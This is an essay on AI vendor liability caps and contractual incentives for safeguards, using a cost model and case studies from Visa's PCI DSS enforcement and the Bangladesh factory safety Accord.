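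Preventing some failures takes care from both the seller and the buyer. An engine, for example, needs good manufacturing and a sensible driver. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) studies such cases. The buyer has no financial reason to be careful if the seller repays the whole loss, and the seller has none if it repays nothing. The best available warranty therefore usually covers part of the loss, although this still weakens both sides' incentives. If the seller repays half, each side gets only half the benefit of its own care.

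A liability cap therefore doesn't prove that a vendor is abusing its power. But this theory doesn't support setting the cap at a year's fees, because that figure is unrelated to what either side could have prevented. The problem also arises partly because neither side can see how careful the other was. If an agent logs every setting and approval, its vendor can check a customer's care much more easily than a carmaker can check a driver's, so the vendor should be able to offer more cover.

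### When a safeguard pays for itself

A simple model shows how large the vendor's liability would need to be. In it, a customer much bigger than the furniture maker pays $200,000 a year for an agent that could cause a loss *L* of $5 million. A safeguard would cost the vendor *k* = $20,000 a year for this customer and would lower the yearly chance of the loss by *d* = 1 percentage point. It would prevent $50,000 of expected loss a year, so it is well worth having.

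The vendor's own gain depends on four other numbers. The customer has a chance *q* of proving a breach and can legally recover a share *r* of its loss, up to the cap *C*. The vendor also loses future business worth *R* after an incident, whether or not anyone proves a breach. A vendor that cares only about money buys the safeguard if

*d* × (*q* × min(*rL*, *C*) + *R*) ≥ *k*

where min(*rL*, *C*) is the smaller of the recoverable loss and the cap.

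Suppose the customer can always prove a breach and recover its whole loss up to the cap, and the vendor loses no business after an incident. With a cap of one year's fees, the safeguard would save the vendor $2,000 a year. The vendor leaves it out, although it would save the customer 24 times as much. The vendor would include the safeguard if the cap rose to $2 million, or ten years' fees. The vendor would also include it under the existing cap if an incident would cost $1.8 million in future business.

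| Chance of proof (*q*) | Recoverable share (*r*) | Cap (*C*) | Lost business (*R*) | Vendor's yearly gain | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $200,000 | None | $2,000 | No |
| 100% | 100% | $2 million | None | $20,000 | Yes, barely |
| 100% | 100% | $200,000 | $1.8 million | $20,000 | Yes, barely |
| 50% | 100% | $2 million | None | $10,000 | No |
| 50% | 100% | $4 million | None | $20,000 | Yes, barely |
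| 100% | 30% | No cap | None | $15,000 | No |
| 50% | 50% | No cap | None | $12,500 | No |

In the last two rows, even unlimited liability doesn't give the vendor enough reason to add the safeguard. The safeguard costs 40 percent of the loss it prevents, so if the vendor wouldn't lose business over a failure, *q* times *r* must be at least 0.4. For a customer that has an even chance of proving its case and can recover half its loss, the product is only 0.25, so negotiating a higher cap alone wouldn't help here. The customer first needs better logs or a clause that names the losses the vendor must repay.

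Vendors usually build a safeguard once for everyone. If this one costs $2 million a year and the vendor has 100 similar customers, the cost is $20,000 per customer. With 1,000 customers it would be $2,000 per customer, and the ordinary cap would be just high enough. So the same weak contract can be enough to motivate a large vendor but not a small one.

One strong contract will rarely change a shared product. If one of the 100 customers wins full liability, the vendor's total gain from the safeguard rises from $200,000 to $248,000, far below the $2 million cost. The gain exceeds the cost only when at least 38 customers have such contracts, and the other 62 then get the safeguard without having asked for it.

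A customer can give the vendor the same incentive with a much smaller penalty by penalizing the missing safeguard instead of the accident. The safeguard costs $20,000 a year and prevents an accident only about once in 100 years of service, so a penalty for accidents must be about $2 million. A penalty for the missing safeguard can be $20,000 a year if an auditor is certain to notice that it is missing, or $40,000 if the auditor would notice half the time. However, the customer has to know which safeguard to ask for, and the vendor may install that one and ignore a better one.

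### The costs of more liability

Vendors will try to pass on the cost of a higher cap. Suppose the safeguard halves the yearly chance of the $5 million loss from 2 to 1 percent, and the vendor also raises its cap from $200,000 to $2 million. The vendor then spends $20,000 on the safeguard and expects to pay $20,000 a year in claims, compared with $4,000 before. If it adds the whole difference to the price, the customer pays $36,000 more, or 18 percent. The customer still saves $30,000 a year on average, because it has fewer losses and recovers more of each one. But a customer that uses the same agent only to draft catalog text would pay for protection it doesn't need, which is a good reason to sell the higher cap as an option.

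Higher caps could also shut out small vendors. Raising a startup's liability beyond what it can pay doesn't make it more careful, and customers who insist on a high cap may reject a startup even if its agent is safer than its rivals'. With fewer vendors left, unhappy customers have fewer alternatives, so the remaining vendors have less reason to worry about losing them.

Market power also affects which liability rule works best. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* compares rules for defective products whose buyers underestimate the danger. If producers must pay for every accident, they choose the right level of safety, but those with market power sell too little. The paper concludes that when market power is large enough, a negligence rule is better, meaning that a firm pays only if it took too little care. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models,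 so customers may do better to demand specific precautions from them than payment for every error.

The threat of lost sales may already give vendors a stronger reason to build safer systems than the threat of damages. Suppose the vendor earns $100,000 a year in profit from each large customer and expects each to stay for five more years. Losing one customer would then cost it $500,000, more than twice what that customer could win under the $200,000 cap. But the vendor would have to lose four customers to justify the safeguard in the example, so other customers would have to hear about the incident and care enough to leave.

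Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers could keep a seller honest without courts. They assumed that every buyer learns of every broken promise, and found that a firm earning no profit beyond its costs will still cheat, because it has no future profit to lose. A firm stays honest only if the price is high enough for its future profits to exceed the one-time gain from cheating. An AI vendor in a price war therefore has a weaker reason to protect its reputation, unless it expects large profits later.

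Wehrt adds that reputation works best against faults that buyers notice quickly. Customers know within minutes that an agent has stopped working, but an agent that slightly overpays some suppliers might run for months before anyone notices, while the vendor signs up more customers. Contracts are most needed for these slow, hidden faults, which are also the hardest to prove. A duty to report serious incidents to all customers would help, because vendors would lose more business after an incident even if their liability caps stayed the same. Confidential settlements reduce that loss by keeping other customers from learning about the incident.

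### How card companies enforce a security standard

The payment card industry has tried penalizing missing safeguards on a large scale. It uses contracts to enforce its security standard, PCI DSS, which applies to any organization that stores, processes or transmits card data. Visa holds banks responsible for compliance, and the banks do the same with the shops whose card payments they handle. The banks have this leverage because a shop needs a bank's approval to accept cards.

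Until the end of 2006, Visa imposed fines only after a data breach, according to Computerwoche's *Visa USA adds financial component to security program*. It then announced monthly fines for banks whose merchants had not shown that they met the standard by a deadline, even without a breach. Visa (2008) put the fines at $25,000 a month for each large merchant and $5,000 for each medium-sized one.

Visa reported that the share of the largest US merchants that had shown compliance rose from about 12 percent in March 2006 to 77 percent at the end of 2007, and it credited its mix of fines, incentives and education. But *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008) reported that the share had already reached 36 percent in December 2006, the month Visa announced the program. More than a third of the increase therefore came before the program could have had much effect.

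Visa's rewards were far larger than its fines. A large merchant's bank faced fines of $300,000 a year, while the technology magazine eWeek reported that the lower card fees Visa reserved for compliant merchants could save the largest ones $10 million to $20 million a year. eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats* says Visa turned to incentives because the threat of fines was having little success. As the deadline approached, Visa softened the consequences for missing it because so many merchants were going to. A customer buying an AI system could similarly pay the vendor a higher fee for each quarter in which an auditor finds the agreed safeguards working.

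Merchants can show compliance without being secure. Many need a passing report from an approved scanning service that looks for weaknesses in their websites. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested six of these services and found that five didn't follow the industry's scanning rules. All six would have certified vulnerable shopping sites.

Many organizations also let their protections lapse between yearly assessments. According to the trade magazine Digital Transactions, Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, found that 80 percent of organizations failed their interim assessments, down from 92.5 percent two years earlier. Full compliance in Verizon's studies peaked at 55.4 percent in 2016 and fell to 27.9 percent in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* describes a "fire and forget" approach, in which companies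 install a control and don't check whether it keeps working. This explanation is plausible because the penalties depended on whether a company passed its assessment, though Verizon benefits when companies worry about compliance.

These figures show that a private rule can get companies to do what an assessor checks, at least on the day of the assessment, but they don't measure how much theft the standard prevented. The vendor of an AI agent can replace the model overnight, so a customer would want unannounced tests of the live system.

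### The Bangladesh factory Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,000 people. Clothing brands had already spent two decades asking suppliers to follow voluntary codes of conduct. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract that bound the brands. About 40 signed at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015.

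Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected each factory and set deadlines for repairs. The inspection results were public. Brands had to help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from any supplier that refused to make them. If a brand broke its own promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, which the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment describes as a first for agreements of this kind.

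*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that by March 2018 the engineers had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories and verified that 97,235 of them, or 74 percent, were fixed. At the start, 97 percent of the factories had exits that could be locked or blocked with a collapsible gate, and 96.5 percent later dealt with the problem. The Accord barred 96 factories from selling to any of its brands. It also identified 50 buildings in such danger of collapse that workers had to leave temporarily.

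Much of the work was late. In 2018, 1,247 factories were behind schedule and 823 still lacked a fire alarm system that met the standard. The inspections continue under a successor agreement. As of June 30, 2026, the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counted 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories, 81 percent of them verified as fixed. The figure was 92 percent for electrical hazards but only 55 percent for fire alarms and detectors. The total keeps changing because inspectors keep finding new hazards.

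The unions did bring arbitration cases against two brands in 2016, and both settled before a hearing, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) explains. One brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to IndustriALL, one of the unions that brought the cases. The $2 million came to only about $13,000 per factory, but it went to repairs, whereas damages usually come too late to prevent harm.

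Anner attributes the Accord's success to its binding terms, its openness, the unions' share of control, the brands' duty to share the costs, and a budget of $11 million a year for engineers and other staff. The joint refusal to buy seems especially important, because a factory that loses some 200 brands at once may have to close, while one that loses a single customer can look for another. In terms of the model, the Accord made *R* very large and applied it when a factory failed to make a repair, rather than after a building collapsed.

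Comparing factories before and after the Accord doesn't prove that the contract caused all the repairs, because Bangladesh was also under heavy pressure from foreign governments. A randomized trial provides stronger evidence, although it tested a program run by a rival group of brands. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2020) studied 84 Bangladeshi factories, 41 of which had the brands enforce a legal requirement for safety committees. Those 41 complied with the law more often and did better on measures of physical safety. Only the well-managed factories improved, however, and workers at the badly managed ones became less satisfied. A strict contract may similarly do little to make AI systems safer if the vendor doesn't know how to test its own models.

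Customers can also undermine their own safety demands by paying less. Anner found that the price US buyers paid for Bangladeshi trousers fell 13 percent after the Rana Plaza factory collapse. A customer that demands more testing from an AI vendor while cutting the vendor's fee may get cheaper tests.

The inspectors' formal independence has since weakened. Factory owners had no say in running the original Accord. After some of them attacked it and the government threatened to shut it down, the RMG Sustainability Council took over its local work in 2020. Brands, unions and manufacturers each hold six of the Council's 18 board seats, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement on Health and Safety*.

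Large customers could copy parts of this design for AI. They could pay one group of testers to examine the agents they all use, publish the faults, and stop buying any agent whose vendor misses a repair deadline. Competition lawyers would have to approve the joint refusal to buy. The testers would have a harder job than the engineers in Bangladesh, because a fault fixed in a model, unlike one fixed in a building, may return with the next update.

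### Have AI vendors changed their engineering because of a contract?

There doesn't seem to be a well-known, documented case of an AI vendor changing how it builds or runs a system because a customer's contract required it. Such changes may still happen without becoming public, since contracts and engineering decisions are usually confidential and a vendor may prefer to present a change as its own idea. Convincing evidence would be a dated contractual promise, an internal request that cites it, and a later product change that other customers' needs don't explain.

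The nearest example is Intercom's fee for each resolved conversation, which reportedly made resolution rates the whole company's priority. But a resolved conversation isn't necessarily a safe or correct one. OpenAI corrected missing refusals after SecureBio reported them, but that fault was found in testing before release, not through a customer's warranty. In cloud computing, too, the best-known improvements followed public failures.

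In the opinion article *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, the consultant Sweeney (2026) argues that a contract "only compensates you after the damage is done". She wants customers to control permissions and audit trails themselves and to make sure they can switch vendors. These steps help even if the vendor changes nothing. She also recommends tying part of the vendor's pay to agreed results, which would give the vendor a reason to act before any damage occurs.

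Sweeney's example is a database supplier, Oracle, that stopped developing software for a server platform in 2011, leaving customers with contracts but no alternatives. A contract achieved more in that dispute than she suggests. Hewlett-Packard, which sold the servers, sued over an earlier agreement with Oracle. In 2012 a California judge ruled that the agreement required Oracle to keep producing the software, and Oracle resumed the work. Hewlett-Packard had a large business at stake and could afford a long lawsuit, and nobody disputed that Oracle had stopped. A judge could order a vendor to restore a missing account check, but would find it much harder to order one to make its model more careful.
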